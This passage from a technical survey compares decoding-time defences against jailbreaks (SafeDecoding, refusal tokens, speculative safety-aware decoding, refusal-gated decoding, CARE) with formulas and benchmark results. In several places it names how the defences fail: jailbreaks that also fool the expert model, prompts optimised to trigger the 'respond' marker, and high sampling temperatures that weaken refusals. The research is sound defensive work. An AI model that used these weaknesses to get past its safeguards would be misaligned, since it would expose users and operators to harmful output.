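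| ProbGuard | One run of a separate model after ten tokens | 3,000 prompts with 16 judged continuations for each unfinished answer; training of a guard |

Park and colleagues' rule adds almost no computation per token, because the model has already computed the logits. SafeProbing increased the average time per answer by 12 per cent when it checked 5 per cent of the steps, and by 48 per cent when it checked 20 per cent. At the higher rate, it was slower than asking the model to assess its finished answer, which added 30 per cent in the same test.

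ProbGuard's processing time does not grow with the length of the answer. The largest guard averaged 36.4 milliseconds per example over 1,000 examples, and the smallest took about 13 milliseconds. For a 500-token answer, the largest guard therefore adds less than 0.1 milliseconds per token. *TrajGuard* (2026), which reads hidden states during decoding, reports 5.2 milliseconds per token. ProbGuard also requires keeping a second model in memory, which takes 3.32 gigabytes for the smallest version.

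The methods also differ in how much of an answer a user may see before it stops. A service can hold back the first five or ten tokens with little noticeable delay, so Park and colleagues' rule and ProbGuard can act before any text appears. Neither checks again after that. SafeProbing keeps checking until the end, but if the service displays tokens as the model writes them, some harmful text may already be visible when a check fails. Checking 5 per cent of steps leaves about 20 tokens between checks on average, and checking 20 per cent leaves about five.

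## Raising the probability of refusal tokens

A detector usually triggers a fixed response, such as blocking the request or cutting off the answer. An operator can instead make refusal tokens more likely and let the model write the rest of the refusal in its own words. The increase can be the same for every request, or it can depend on a second model or on special training.

### Adding a constant to the refusal logits

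The simplest boost adds a constant $d$ to the logit of every refusal token at the first position of the answer. To find its effect on the refusal mass $M$, let $Z$ be the sum of the exponentials of all logits. Before the boost, refusal tokens contribute $MZ$ to this sum and all other tokens contribute $(1-M)Z$. Adding $d$ to a logit multiplies its exponential by $e^d$, so the refusal tokens now contribute $MZe^d$ and the rest stays the same. $Z$ cancels, and the new refusal mass is

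$$M' = \frac{M e^d}{1 - M + M e^d}$$

The result is simpler in log-odds, where the boost just adds $d$:

$$\ln\frac{M'}{1-M'} = \ln\frac{M}{1-M} + d$$

In the invented example used earlier, the harmful request had a refusal mass of 0.101 and the harmless one 0.005. With $d = 3$ and a temperature of 1, these rise to about 0.69 and 0.09. The model is now likely to refuse the harmful request, but it also opens its answer to the harmless one with a refusal token about once in eleven times instead of once in 200. Suppose that 99 out of 100 requests resemble the harmless one and the other resembles the harmful one. For every 100 requests, the boost then adds an average of almost nine answers to harmless requests that open with a refusal token, and less than one such answer to a harmful request.

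The effect is different with greedy decoding, because the boost matters only if it changes which token is most likely. "I" scores 2 lower than "Sure" after the harmful request and 5 lower after the harmless one, so any $d$ between 2 and 5 would change the opening of the harmful answer but not the harmless one. These gaps overlap much more across real harmful and harmless requests, so no constant will separate them this cleanly.

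A temperature above 1 weakens the boost. If the program divides the logits by $T$ after adding $d$, the log-odds rise by only $d/T$. At a temperature of 2, the same boost gives refusal masses of 0.58 and 0.22, which are closer together than at a temperature of 1.

A constant boost also does little when the refusal mass is close to zero. With $d = 3$, a mass of 0.000001 rises to only about 0.00002. Raising it to 0.5 would take $d = 13.8$, which would also push the harmless example's refusal mass above 0.999. The boost shifts every request by the same amount in log-odds, so it adds no information about which requests are harmful.

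Boosting refusal tokens does not always lead to a refusal. In the harmful example, the token "I" makes up 88 per cent of the refusal tokens' total probability both before and after the boost, but many compliant answers also start with "I".

### How SafeDecoding sets the boost

SafeDecoding, the defence by Xu and colleagues, replaces the constant with an amount that depends on the request. It compares the main model with an expert model, a copy of the main model with stronger safety training. It then raises the probability of tokens to which the expert assigns a higher probability than the main model does, and lowers the probability of the rest.

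To build the expert, Xu and colleagues wrote 36 harmful requests, two for each of 18 categories such as theft, weapons and self-harm. The main model answered each request twice, and GPT-4 checked whether each answer was an explicit refusal. They fine-tuned the expert on the refusals, at most 72, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Fine-tuning took less than a minute per model.

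The expert learns from the main model's own refusals because public training data would shift the expert's first-token probabilities too far from the main model's. The two models might then have few likely tokens in common, and the shared ones might make no sense at that point in a sentence.

When a request arrives, both models compute their probabilities for the next token. SafeDecoding first selects the candidates. It takes the $k$ most likely tokens from each model and keeps those on both lists, using the smallest $k$ that leaves at least $c$ tokens:

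$$\mathcal{V} = \mathcal{V}_k \cap \mathcal{V}'_k \quad \text{with the smallest } k \text{ for which } |\mathcal{V}| \geq c$$

Here $\mathcal{V}_k$ is the main model's list and $\mathcal{V}'_k$ is the expert's. Each candidate $x$ then gets a new value from its probability $p$ under the main model and $p'$ under the expert:

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p'(x) - p(x)\big)$$

The result is the main model's distribution when $\alpha$ is 0 and the expert's when $\alpha$ is 1. Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3, which goes well past the expert's distribution, so the formula becomes $3p' - 2p$. They set $c$ to 5 and apply the method only to the first two tokens, since the opening largely determines whether the model refuses. The main model writes the rest alone. Using the method throughout would make answers to ordinary users too cautious and require running the expert at every step.

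The table applies the formula to the harmful request from the example, with an invented expert. $c$ is 4 because the example has only four tokens. The two models' top three tokens have only "Sure" and "I" in common, so $k$ has to rise to 4, which admits all four tokens.

| Token | Main model, $p$ | Expert, $p'$ | $3p' - 2p$ | Negatives set to zero | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.657 | 0.10 | −1.01 | 0 | 0.04 |
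| "Here" | 0.242 | 0.05 | −0.33 | 0 | 0.08 |
| "I" | 0.089 | 0.70 | 1.92 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| "Sorry" | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

With $\alpha$ at 3, the formula gives a token a negative value, which cannot be a probability, whenever the expert gives that token less than two thirds of the probability that the main model does. Xu and colleagues state only that they normalise the values to add up to one. This doesn't remove the negative values, because the four values in the table already add up to one. The last two columns show two possible solutions. One sets negative values to zero and rescales the others. The other applies softmax to all the values, an option that Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) name in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, which builds on SafeDecoding.

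The choice makes little difference for the harmful request but can matter a lot for a harmless one. Suppose the expert gives "Sure", "Here", "I" and "Sorry" probabilities of 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 after the harmless request. The formula gives 0.65, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.03. No value is negative, so the total probability of the refusal tokens "I" and "Sorry" stays at 0.14. Softmax would raise it to 0.41, because it turns small differences between values into nearly equal probabilities. An operator who samples the first tokens should therefore avoid plain softmax or test it carefully. With greedy decoding, which Xu and colleagues used in their main experiments, both solutions choose the same token.

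SafeDecoding can raise the probability of tokens that a constant boost barely affects. If the main model gives "Sorry" a probability of one in a million and the expert gives it 0.7, the new value is 2.1. However, "Sorry" must be among the candidates. In the example, a $c$ of 2 would have stopped the selection at "Sure" and "I", excluding "Sorry".

The formula also implies that the method fails when the expert gives the same probabilities as the main model, because $P$ then equals $p$. A jailbreak that works equally well on both models therefore gets through. If the expert is less likely to refuse than the main model, the method lowers the probability of refusal. For example, if the main model's refusal mass is 0.9 and the expert's is 0.7, the combined value is 3 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.3.

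### Results on models from 2023

Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding in 2024 on five open models from 2023. The table shows attack success rates (%) for three of them, without and with the defence. SAP30 is a set of partly machine-generated attack prompts, and the last row covers jailbreak templates collected online.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Guanaco-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100 → 4 | 32 → 0 | 98 → 18 |
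| AutoDAN | 88 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 98 → 10 |
| PAIR | 88 → 4 | 18 → 4 | 72 → 6 |
| DeepInception | 100 → 0 | 10 → 0 | 100 → 2 |
| SAP30 | 83 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 80 → 16 |
| Templates | 40 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 59 → 4 |

These rates come from the keyword test described earlier. GPT-4's harm ratings on Vicuna support them, with averages between 3.62 and 4.92 out of 5 without the defence and between 1.08 and 1.44 with it.

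The ratings look worse for Guanaco under DeepInception. The attack success rate fell to 2 per cent, but the average harm score fell only from 4.34 to 2.54, so many of the answers must have contained both a refusal phrase and harmful material. This fits the earlier finding that 31 of 250 answers refused and then complied. SafeDecoding controls only two tokens, so the model can still comply after starting with a refusal.

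The defence was weakest on Dolphin, a version of Llama 2 released as "uncensored". Plain harmful requests from AdvBench succeeded 66 per cent of the time, down only from 90 per cent. DeepInception still succeeded every time, and its average harm score rose from 3.04 to 3.60. Dolphin seldom refused, so Xu and colleagues had to instruct it to reject requests to get training data for its expert. An expert trained on these responses may not be much more likely to refuse than Dolphin itself.

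SafeDecoding hardly affected answers to ordinary requests. On MT-Bench, which rates answers to tasks such as writing, maths and coding from 1 to 10, Vicuna's score went from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama 2's from 6.38 to 6.07. Comparing SafeDecoding with the expert alone shows why the combination is useful. The attack columns give success rates in per cent for Vicuna.

| Version | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | MT-Bench score |
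|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 100 | 88 | 88 | 100 | 6.70 |
| Expert | 8 | 8 | 18 | 0 | 3.46 |
| SafeDecoding | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6.63 |

The expert does badly on everyday tasks because it often refuses them. SafeDecoding avoids most of these refusals, probably because the main model generates nearly the whole answer and candidate tokens must be likely under both models. It also resists attacks slightly better than the expert, as expected when $\alpha$ is greater than 1.

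Xu and colleagues also tried using the expert as a classifier by asking it whether a prompt was harmful. On Vicuna, AutoDAN still succeeded 70 per cent of the time and DeepInception 98 per cent. The Llama 2 expert often replied to the prompt instead of classifying it. The experts' tendency to refuse was therefore a better signal than their explicit judgement, at least in models of this age.

The method can sometimes use one expert for several models. An expert based on Vicuna and trained on answers from several models protected Llama 2 and Guanaco about as well as their own experts did. Sharing an expert is easier here because all three models belong to the Llama family, and the formula has to match tokens between the expert's vocabulary and the model's.

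SafeDecoding increased the average time per token by 7 per cent on Vicuna and 3 per cent on Llama 2, compared with 18 and 45 per cent for having the model examine its finished answer. In further tests on Vicuna, attacks succeeded less often with a larger $\alpha$, a larger $c$ or more controlled tokens, but the gains levelled off at an $\alpha$ of 3, a $c$ of 7 and two tokens. With top-p sampling, the defence weakened somewhat as p increased, because sampling sometimes picked the harmful openings that the formula had made less likely.

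### Later tests on newer models

Xu and colleagues used MT-Bench and Just-Eval to test ordinary tasks, but neither focuses on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Howard and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on such requests with Llama-3.1-8B. They used an $\alpha$ of 3, a $c$ of 5 and two controlled tokens, then sampled the rest of the answer at a temperature of 2. All results are percentages.

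| Benchmark | Harmful refused, no defence | Harmful refused, SafeDecoding | Harmless answered, no defence | Harmless answered, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 86.30 | 99.70 | 88.10 | 33.90 |
| XSTest | 91.25 | 98.05 | 88.52 | 56.24 |
| WildJailbreak | 71.92 | 93.39 | 92.96 | 70.86 |

SafeDecoding refused nearly all the harmful requests in JailbreakBench but answered only a third of the harmless ones. The high temperature does not explain this, because the undefended model answered most of the same requests at that temperature and SafeDecoding chose its two tokens deterministically. The prompts were plain requests without jailbreaks, so the test shows the defence's drawback better than its benefit.

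The expert may explain part of the result, because Howard and colleagues used the official SafeDecoding expert for Llama 3, which does not exactly match Llama 3.1. Any difference between the two versions becomes part of $p' - p$, and the formula triples it. The two models also ran as separate programs that exchanged only their 20 most likely tokens. In a pilot, the list of shared candidates was incomplete at 21 per cent of the controlled steps. A matching expert might do better, but it would still have learned only from refusals.

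This test also shows that speed figures can mislead. SafeDecoding took 4 per cent longer than the undefended model overall, but it took only about 30 per cent of the usual time on harmless JailbreakBench requests and others that the model normally answered. It was faster on these because it refused about 63 per cent of them, and refusals are shorter than full answers.

Zhao and colleagues tested how well SafeDecoding protects against jailbreaks and found little benefit. It raised the average defence success rate over seven attacks from 31.0 to 32.7 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.3 to 19.3 per cent on Mistral-7B. Against AutoDAN, which SafeDecoding had stopped completely on Vicuna, Qwen's rate rose only from 14.0 to 18.8 per cent.

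The average gain on Qwen is small because large changes in opposite directions partly offset each other. The rate rose from 26.7 to 37.9 per cent under AutoDAN-Turbo and from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent under DRA. Under IFSJ, an attack that puts example conversations in the prompt, it fell from 93.8 to 67.5 per cent. Qwen already resisted this attack well, so an expert that resisted it less would have shifted the combined probabilities towards compliance.

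In these tests, SafeDecoding made Llama 3.1 refuse far too much but left Qwen almost as vulnerable as before. The expert probably accounts for much of the difference. Howard and colleagues note that no compatible official expert exists for Qwen2.5, so Zhao and colleagues presumably had to train one. Training an expert on a few dozen plain harmful requests may teach it to refuse anything that looks sensitive, but not to recognise a well-disguised request. It would then refuse harmless questions about dangerous subjects and still follow a jailbreak.

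Zhao and colleagues were also comparing SafeDecoding with their own method, so they had less reason than SafeDecoding's inventors to tune it. Even so, the results on Vicuna no longer support a general claim that SafeDecoding stops jailbreaks. An operator would need to test each combination of main model and expert on both disguised harmful requests and harmless requests on sensitive topics.

### Using a much smaller expert

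Fine-tuning an expert as large as the main model takes a lot of compute when the main model is large. In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang and colleagues tried a much smaller expert, pairing Llama-2-13B with a 1.1-billion-parameter version of TinyLlama. They had trained the small model to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening, and they wanted to give the large model the same ability.

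They first put the small model directly into SafeDecoding's formula. To measure safety, they gave the combined model the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer and checked whether it continued. They measured usefulness with school maths problems. No value of $\alpha$ worked well for both, because a large $\alpha$ badly reduced the maths score and a small one gave too little protection.

The term $p' - p$ captures every difference between the models, including differences in ability. If the large model can predict the next step of a calculation and the small one cannot, the formula lowers the probability of the correct token just as it would lower that of a harmful one. An expert made from the main model has nearly the same abilities, so more of the difference reflects its safety training.

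Wang and colleagues also change how the method chooses candidates. An intersection can exclude a correct token that the small model considers unlikely, and it can exclude a refusal token that the large model considers unlikely. Their method therefore switches between two rules, depending on how often the small model's suggested tokens are accepted under the combined probabilities. When agreement is high, it uses the intersection but falls back on the large model's own list if none of that model's top few tokens survive. When agreement is low, it uses the union of the two lists:

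$$\mathcal{U} = \mathcal{V}_c \cup \mathcal{V}'_c$$

In the example with "Sure", "Here", "I" and "Sorry", the large and small models have no top-two tokens in common, so the intersection is empty. The union contains all four tokens, including both refusal tokens. The small model must still use the same vocabulary as the large one, but it can come from a different family.

### Training a dedicated refusal token

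All these methods use ordinary words as controls. A developer who controls the training can instead add a token whose only purpose is to signal a refusal.

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama-3-8B in this way. They put a special refuse marker in front of every training answer that was a refusal, and a respond marker in front of every other answer. After training, the model produces one of the markers before it writes anything else. The probability of the refuse marker after a prompt $x$ works as a danger score, and the operator sets a threshold $\theta$:

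$$\text{emit the refuse marker if} \quad p(\text{refuse} \mid x) > \theta$$

The marker also guides the text that follows. In one example, the model was asked when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. It replied that the author was H. G. Wells after the refuse marker, but accepted the false premise and gave 1952 as the date after the respond marker.

Adding a constant to the marker's logit has a similar effect to lowering the threshold. Suppose the two markers share all the probability and the program picks the more likely one. With a boost of $d$, it picks the refuse marker when $p\,e^d > 1 - p$, which is the same as

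$$p > \frac{1}{1 + e^d}$$

A threshold of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a boost of about 2.2, and a boost of 4 corresponds to a threshold of about 0.018.

Most of the training and test requests came from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should decline or correct. Only one of its five categories concerns safety. The others cover requests that treat the model as a person, questions with no definite answer, incomplete requests, and tasks the model cannot perform. The test set contains 1,000 requests from these five categories and 379 contrast requests, which look similar but that the model should answer. Jain and colleagues report the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses refusals or refuses too often.

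Even without a threshold, the markers raised the F1 score from 0.918 to 0.940 and cut refusals of contrast requests from 18.2 to 13.3 per cent. Refusals in the safety category, already at 99.2 per cent, rose to 99.5. The benefit varies between models. On a Mistral model, F1 rose only from 0.936 to 0.939, and refusals of contrast requests increased from 12.1 to 14.5 per cent.

Lowering the threshold to 0.1 caused the same problem as a constant boost. The model refused all safety requests, but refusals of contrast requests rose from 13.3 to 22.8 per cent, and F1 fell to 0.938. To control refusals more precisely, Jain and colleagues trained another version with a separate refuse marker for each category. They then applied the 0.1 threshold only to the two markers for requests that treat the model as a person and questions with no definite answer.

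| Setting | F1 | Refused: model treated as a person (%) | Refused: no definite answer (%) | Refused: safety (%) | Refused: contrast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0.935 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 99.2 | 11.6 |
| Threshold of 0.1 for two markers | 0.946 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 98.7 | 11.9 |

A logit boost of 4 on the same two markers gave an F1 score of 0.943. Jain and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test requests themselves, so the gain would probably be smaller on new requests. They also added up the probabilities of all five refuse markers and compared the total with one threshold. This total is the refusal mass, computed here from tokens with a fixed meaning. The best threshold, 0.6, raised F1 from 0.938 to 0.946.

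A marker does not guarantee the matching behaviour. Of the answers that followed the refuse marker, a judge model classified 1,019 as refusals and 29 as ordinary answers. Of those that followed the respond marker, it classified 277 as ordinary answers and 46 as refusals. Many of the 29 began with a disclaimer, such as that the model has no personal opinions, and then gave useful information, which is often the right response.

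Completely suppressing the refuse marker also leaves much of the refusal behaviour in place. On XSTest, this lowered full refusals of harmless prompts from 16.4 to 5.6 per cent, and of harmful prompts from 90.5 to 63.5 per cent. Because the marker controls only part of what the model learned about refusing, a wrong marker does not remove all protection, but this also limits how far an operator can reduce over-refusal.

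The marker's probability is also not an exact estimate of how often the model will refuse. Jain and colleagues measured an average gap of 0.27 between the predicted and observed refusal rates, which fell to 0.23 when they recomputed the probabilities at a temperature of 2. A threshold of 0.1 therefore does not mean that the operator accepts a one in ten chance of refusal, and the operator has to measure its effect.

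SafeDecoding may refuse so many harmless requests because its expert learns from refusals alone. Jain and colleagues trained models to refuse questions about recent events that they could not know about. When the new training data contained only refusals, the models also began to refuse about 15 per cent of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding an equal number of similar but answerable questions prevented this. Contrast examples of this kind might make SafeDecoding's expert more selective.

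Jain and colleagues' method improves control over refusals on ordinary traffic, but they assume that users are not malicious and report no tests with jailbreaks. They point out that an attacker could optimise a prompt to make the model produce the respond marker, much as existing attacks optimise prompts to make a model begin with "Sure". A user who could type the marker might switch off part of the refusal behaviour, so the service has to keep both markers out of user input.

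## Intervening only when the signal appears

Boosting refusal on every request also makes the model more likely to refuse harmless ones. A gate limits these mistaken refusals by applying the intervention only when the danger signal reaches a threshold. With a constant boost, for example, the program raises the refusal logits only if the refusal mass reaches the threshold.

The table shows a gate at 0.05 applied to the earlier invented example, where the refusal mass is 0.101 after the harmful request and 0.005 after the harmless one.

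| | Refusal mass, harmful request | Refusal mass, harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| No boost | 0.101 | 0.005 |
| Boost of 3 on every request | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Boost of 3 behind the gate | 0.69 | 0.005 |
| Boost of 6 on every request | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Boost of 6 behind the gate | 0.98 | 0.005 |

Because the gate never applies the boost to the harmless request, the operator can choose a boost strong enough that the model almost certainly refuses the harmful one. Without a gate, a boost of 6 would also make two out of three harmless answers begin with a refusal token.

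However, this gate can boost refusal on harmless requests and miss harmful ones. A harmless request with a refusal mass of 0.06 rises to 0.56 under a boost of 3, with or without the gate. A harmful request with a mass of 0.03 stays there because the gate does not open, although the same boost applied to every request would raise it to 0.38. Researchers have therefore tried other triggers and other actions once the gate opens.

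### Measuring agreement with a small model

Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD), by Wang and colleagues, pairs a large model with a much smaller safety-trained one and is the closest method to a gated boost. Its trigger comes from speculative sampling, a common way to speed up large models. The small model drafts the next three tokens, and the large model processes all three in a single run. At each position, SSD picks a token from the combined probabilities of both models. If the pick matches the draft, SSD moves on to the next drafted token. Otherwise, it keeps the pick, deletes the rest of the draft and has the small model write a new one.

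The match ratio is the share of tokens for which the pick matched the draft. SSD computes it over consecutive bins of $b = 7$ tokens:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{b} \sum_{n=(i-1)b+1}^{ib} I(n)$$

Here $I(n)$ is 1 if token $n$ came from the draft and 0 otherwise. After an ordinary request, both models tend to begin a helpful answer, so the ratio is high. After a successful jailbreak, the large model begins to comply while the small one tends to refuse, so the ratio falls.

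SSD uses the match ratio to choose whether to take its candidates from the intersection or the union of the two models' lists of likely tokens. It starts with the intersection and, after each bin, compares the ratio with a threshold that starts at 0.6. At that threshold, five matches out of seven (0.71) keep the intersection, while four (0.57) switch SSD to the union. The switch also increases the small model's influence by raising the factor $\alpha$, which was 3 in SafeDecoding, from 0.3 to 0.8 on the Llama 2 models. The paper's pseudocode reverses the comparison, but its text and diagram both describe the rule given here.

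Every bin that does not cause a switch lowers the threshold by 0.1, because the models agree more as the text gets longer. A switch resets it to 0.6. If SSD stays with the intersection for the first six bins, the threshold reaches zero after 42 tokens, and SSD can hardly switch after that. SSD also cannot switch during the first seven tokens, and by then the large model may already have begun a harmful answer. SSD therefore depends on a small model that can return to a refusal after a harmful opening.

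Wang and colleagues tested this ability with the 20-token harmful openings described earlier. The table compares SSD with training the large model itself to recover from such openings. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Defence | Harmful answers | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 34.2 | 15.9 |
| | SSD | 5.8 | 13.7 |
| | Training the large model | 4.5 | 11.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | None | 32.4 | 32.3 |
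| | SSD | 5.5 | 26.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | None | 68.8 | 24.6 |
| | SSD | 10.3 | 22.4 |
| | Training the large model | 26.7 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 49.8 | 81.8 |
| | SSD | 5.9 | 75.2 |
| | Training the large model | 1.5 | 10.3 |

SafeDecoding made no difference on Llama-2-7B, where 34.6 per cent of the answers were harmful. Its expert had learned to open with a refusal, which helps little when the attacker has already written the opening. On Llama 3.1, training the large model gave the best protection but destroyed most of its ability in maths. SSD avoided that, but it still reduced Llama-2-13B's maths score by almost a fifth, a larger loss than the paper's description of usefulness as "largely intact" suggests.

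SSD works less well against jailbreaks that do not supply an opening. On Vicuna, it cut the attack success rate from 80 to 18 per cent for PAIR and from 86 to 10 per cent for GCG, whereas SafeDecoding cut them to 4 and 0 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because TinyLlama, the small model used here, differs too much from Vicuna in conversational style. A difference in style also lowers the match ratio on harmless requests, so it would make both the trigger and the boost less reliable.

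The gate's main benefit is that it adds little over-refusal. Llama-2-7B wrongly refused 20.0 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest without a defence and 20.8 per cent with SSD, as classified by a judge model. The figure was 28.4 per cent with SafeDecoding, which has no gate, and 29.6 per cent after training the large model.

A stronger boost before the switch can weaken the defence by hiding the disagreement that should trigger the switch. The match ratio compares the small model with the combination of both models, so a larger $\alpha$ before the switch pulls the combination towards the small model and raises the ratio. When Wang and colleagues increased this $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.6 on Llama-2-7B, the share of harmful answers in the 20-token test rose from 5.5 to 8.2 per cent.

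SSD took 8 per cent less time per token than the undefended model on Vicuna, 11 per cent less on Llama-2-7B and 29 per cent less on Llama-2-13B. These savings come from speculative sampling, so a service that already uses it is unlikely to save more time by adding SSD. The operator also has to train the small model and keep it in memory.

### Checking for a refusal before sampling

A high temperature can turn a refusal into an answer without any jailbreak. Suppose the token that opens a refusal has a logit 3 higher than the only other candidate. Greedy decoding always picks it. Sampling picks it 95 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 82 per cent of the time at a temperature of 2. Qwen3.8-27B shows the same decline. Of the JailbreakBench prompts it refused under greedy decoding, it still refused 97.1 per cent at a temperature of 1, 95.7 per cent at 1.5 and 87.1 per cent at 2.

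Operators use high temperatures to get more varied text, for instance in fiction. Refusal-gated decoding (RGD), the method by Howard and colleagues, keeps that variety for requests the model would answer and keeps the greedy refusal for the others. It works in five steps:

1. The model processes the prompt, and the program stores the intermediate results.
2. The model writes up to three tokens with greedy decoding. After each one, the program compares this probe with a list of known refusal openings.
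3. If the probe no longer matches the list, the program deletes it and samples an answer at the high temperature, starting again from the stored prompt.
4. If the probe still matches after three tokens, greedy decoding continues, and any later mismatch again leads to deletion and ordinary sampling.
5. If the probe reaches its end or the limit of 128 tokens while it still matches, the program returns it as the answer.

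A probe matches if it begins with a listed opening or could still become one. For example, "I" matches because it could become "I cannot", but "I think" does not. Most harmless answers stop matching almost immediately, so the probe used only 1.4 to 3.1 extra tokens on average, depending on the model.

The list combines the refusal phrases from JailbreakBench, a few handwritten ones and openings that Howard and colleagues learned separately for each model. To learn the openings, they had each model answer 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, once greedily and ten times at a temperature of 1, and a classifier labelled the answers. They then collected openings from refusals that the standard phrases had missed and kept an opening only if at least 98 per cent of the answers that began with it were refusals. This added 2 to 20 openings per model.

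The gate does not alter the answers to prompts that it lets through. Let $R(x)$ be 1 if the probe for prompt $x$ ends as a refusal and 0 if it does not, and let $P_T(y \mid x)$ be the probability of answer $y$ under ordinary sampling at temperature $T$. Then

$$P_{\text{RGD}}(y \mid x) = P_T(y \mid x) \quad \text{whenever } R(x) = 0$$

This holds partly because greedy decoding involves no chance, so $R$ depends only on the prompt and cannot favour some sampled answers over others. It also holds because the program deletes the probe before sampling starts. If the program kept the probe, every answer to the harmless request in the invented example would begin with "Sure", whereas answers sampled without it at a temperature of 2 would begin with "Here" more than a third of the time. In practice, small rounding differences can occasionally change a greedy probe between runs.

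Howard and colleagues tested RGD on seven open models with 2,650 prompts from JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak. At a temperature of 2, RGD preserved an average of 98.3 per cent of greedy refusals, compared with 91.9 per cent under ordinary sampling. The largest improvement was for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak, from 84.0 to 96.1 per cent. Writing a complete greedy answer before deciding preserved no more refusals than RGD, but it almost doubled the median response time for requests that the model would answer. RGD increased that time by 2.2 to 4.3 per cent, and a variant that reads the model's hidden state increased it by at most 0.5 per cent.

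RGD helps more against a user who tries again, because it returns the same greedy refusal every time. With ten samples per prompt, it cut the share of refused prompts that drew at least one coherent non-refusal from 14.5–38.2 per cent, depending on the model, to 1.5–11.9 per cent.

The remaining failures occur when the probe misses a refusal and sampling then produces something else. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe missed 20.3 per cent of greedy refusals, mostly because they opened with a deflection or unlisted wording. About four fifths of the samples that followed were still refusals, so the overall loss was only 4.3 per cent. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe missed 2.5 per cent, but 40 per cent of the samples that followed were not refusals. A short list is therefore riskier on a model whose refusals weaken more at high temperatures.

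A false alarm does little harm under RGD because the user still gets an answer. If the list contains "I'm sorry" and the model greedily begins "I'm sorry to hear about your dog", the user receives the rest of that greedy answer, which is less varied than a sampled one. At least 98.1 per cent of the prompts that the models would answer still went to ordinary sampling. Shieldstral, a separate classifier that screens prompts, preserved a similar share of refusals but sent 40 to 53 per cent of the JailbreakBench prompts that the models would answer to greedy decoding.

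RGD preserves the model's greedy refusals, including the unjustified ones, and adds no others. In the invented example, the greedy answer to the harmful request begins with "Sure", so the probe ends after one token and the program samples an answer as usual, even though the refusal mass of 0.101 is above the 0.05 gate. A jailbreak that makes the greedy answer compliant gets through in the same way. The published results do not cover such jailbreaks, since even the WildJailbreak prompts in the test were plain requests. RGD also does not prevent sampling from occasionally turning a harmless greedy answer into a harmful one, which happened in 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of samples at a temperature of 2.

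### What happens with a gate at 0.05

Howard and colleagues also tested a softer version of RGD that resembles the gate in the invented example. When the greedy token breaks the match with the list, this version adds up the probabilities of the likely next tokens that would keep the match. If the sum reaches a threshold, it appends the most probable of these tokens and continues the probe. After the harmful request in the example, "Sure" would break the match, but the probabilities of "I" and "Sorry" would add up to 0.101, so the probe would continue from "I". After the harmless request, the sum of 0.005 would be too low, and sampling would begin.

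The soft version can therefore produce refusals that greedy decoding would not. The test used Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 2. The table shows the percentage of prompts that the model handled correctly, by refusing harmful ones and answering harmless ones.

| Benchmark | Strict matching | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 89.4 | 88.5 | 86.2 | 84.0 |
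| XSTest | 90.9 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 88.0 |
| WildJailbreak | 83.8 | 84.4 | 84.9 | 85.3 |

On JailbreakBench and XSTest, lower thresholds reduced accuracy. The model kept almost all of its greedy refusals in every version, so the drop must come from new refusals of harmless requests. Both benchmarks contain many harmless questions on dangerous-sounding subjects, where a moderate refusal mass is common. On WildJailbreak, the additional refusals were more often of harmful requests, but the gain was only 1.5 percentage points.

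The soft version is harsher than a boost of 3 because it appends the refusal-like token outright instead of making it more likely. It also counts "I" as a possible refusal and can apply the test at up to three positions. A milder boost with a more specific list might do better. Still, this is the most direct evidence on the gate in the example, and the 0.05 threshold does not separate real requests on sensitive subjects as cleanly as it separates the two invented ones. Howard and colleagues kept strict matching as the default.

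### Rolling back and continuing differently

A gate at the start of the answer cannot catch harm that appears later. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps checking as the answer is written and can undo the most recent part. Its trigger is a separate guard model, which reads the request and the text so far and classifies the text as safe or unsafe. CARE does not use the main model's token probabilities, but the design would work with any reliable signal.

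CARE holds the newest 40 tokens in a buffer hidden from the user and displays older tokens as they leave it. The guard checks the whole text after every 20 new tokens. If it finds the text unsafe, CARE deletes the 40 hidden tokens, restores the model's stored computation to the point before them, and has the model write a replacement under some intervention. The guard then checks the replacement, and CARE can try up to five times.

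The paper proposes an intervention called introspection. The program shows the model the request and its own unsafe text, and prompts it for a brief self-criticism that begins "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This criticism fills the buffer, and the model continues from there. Introspection has much the same purpose as boosting refusal tokens, but it works by changing the text that the model continues.

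Hu and colleagues first showed why an intervention on every request is a problem. They used contrastive decoding, which subtracts the logits $z^{\text{unsafe}}$ of an "uncensored" version of the model, multiplied by a factor $\alpha$, from those of the normal one:

$$z' = z - \alpha\, z^{\text{unsafe}}$$

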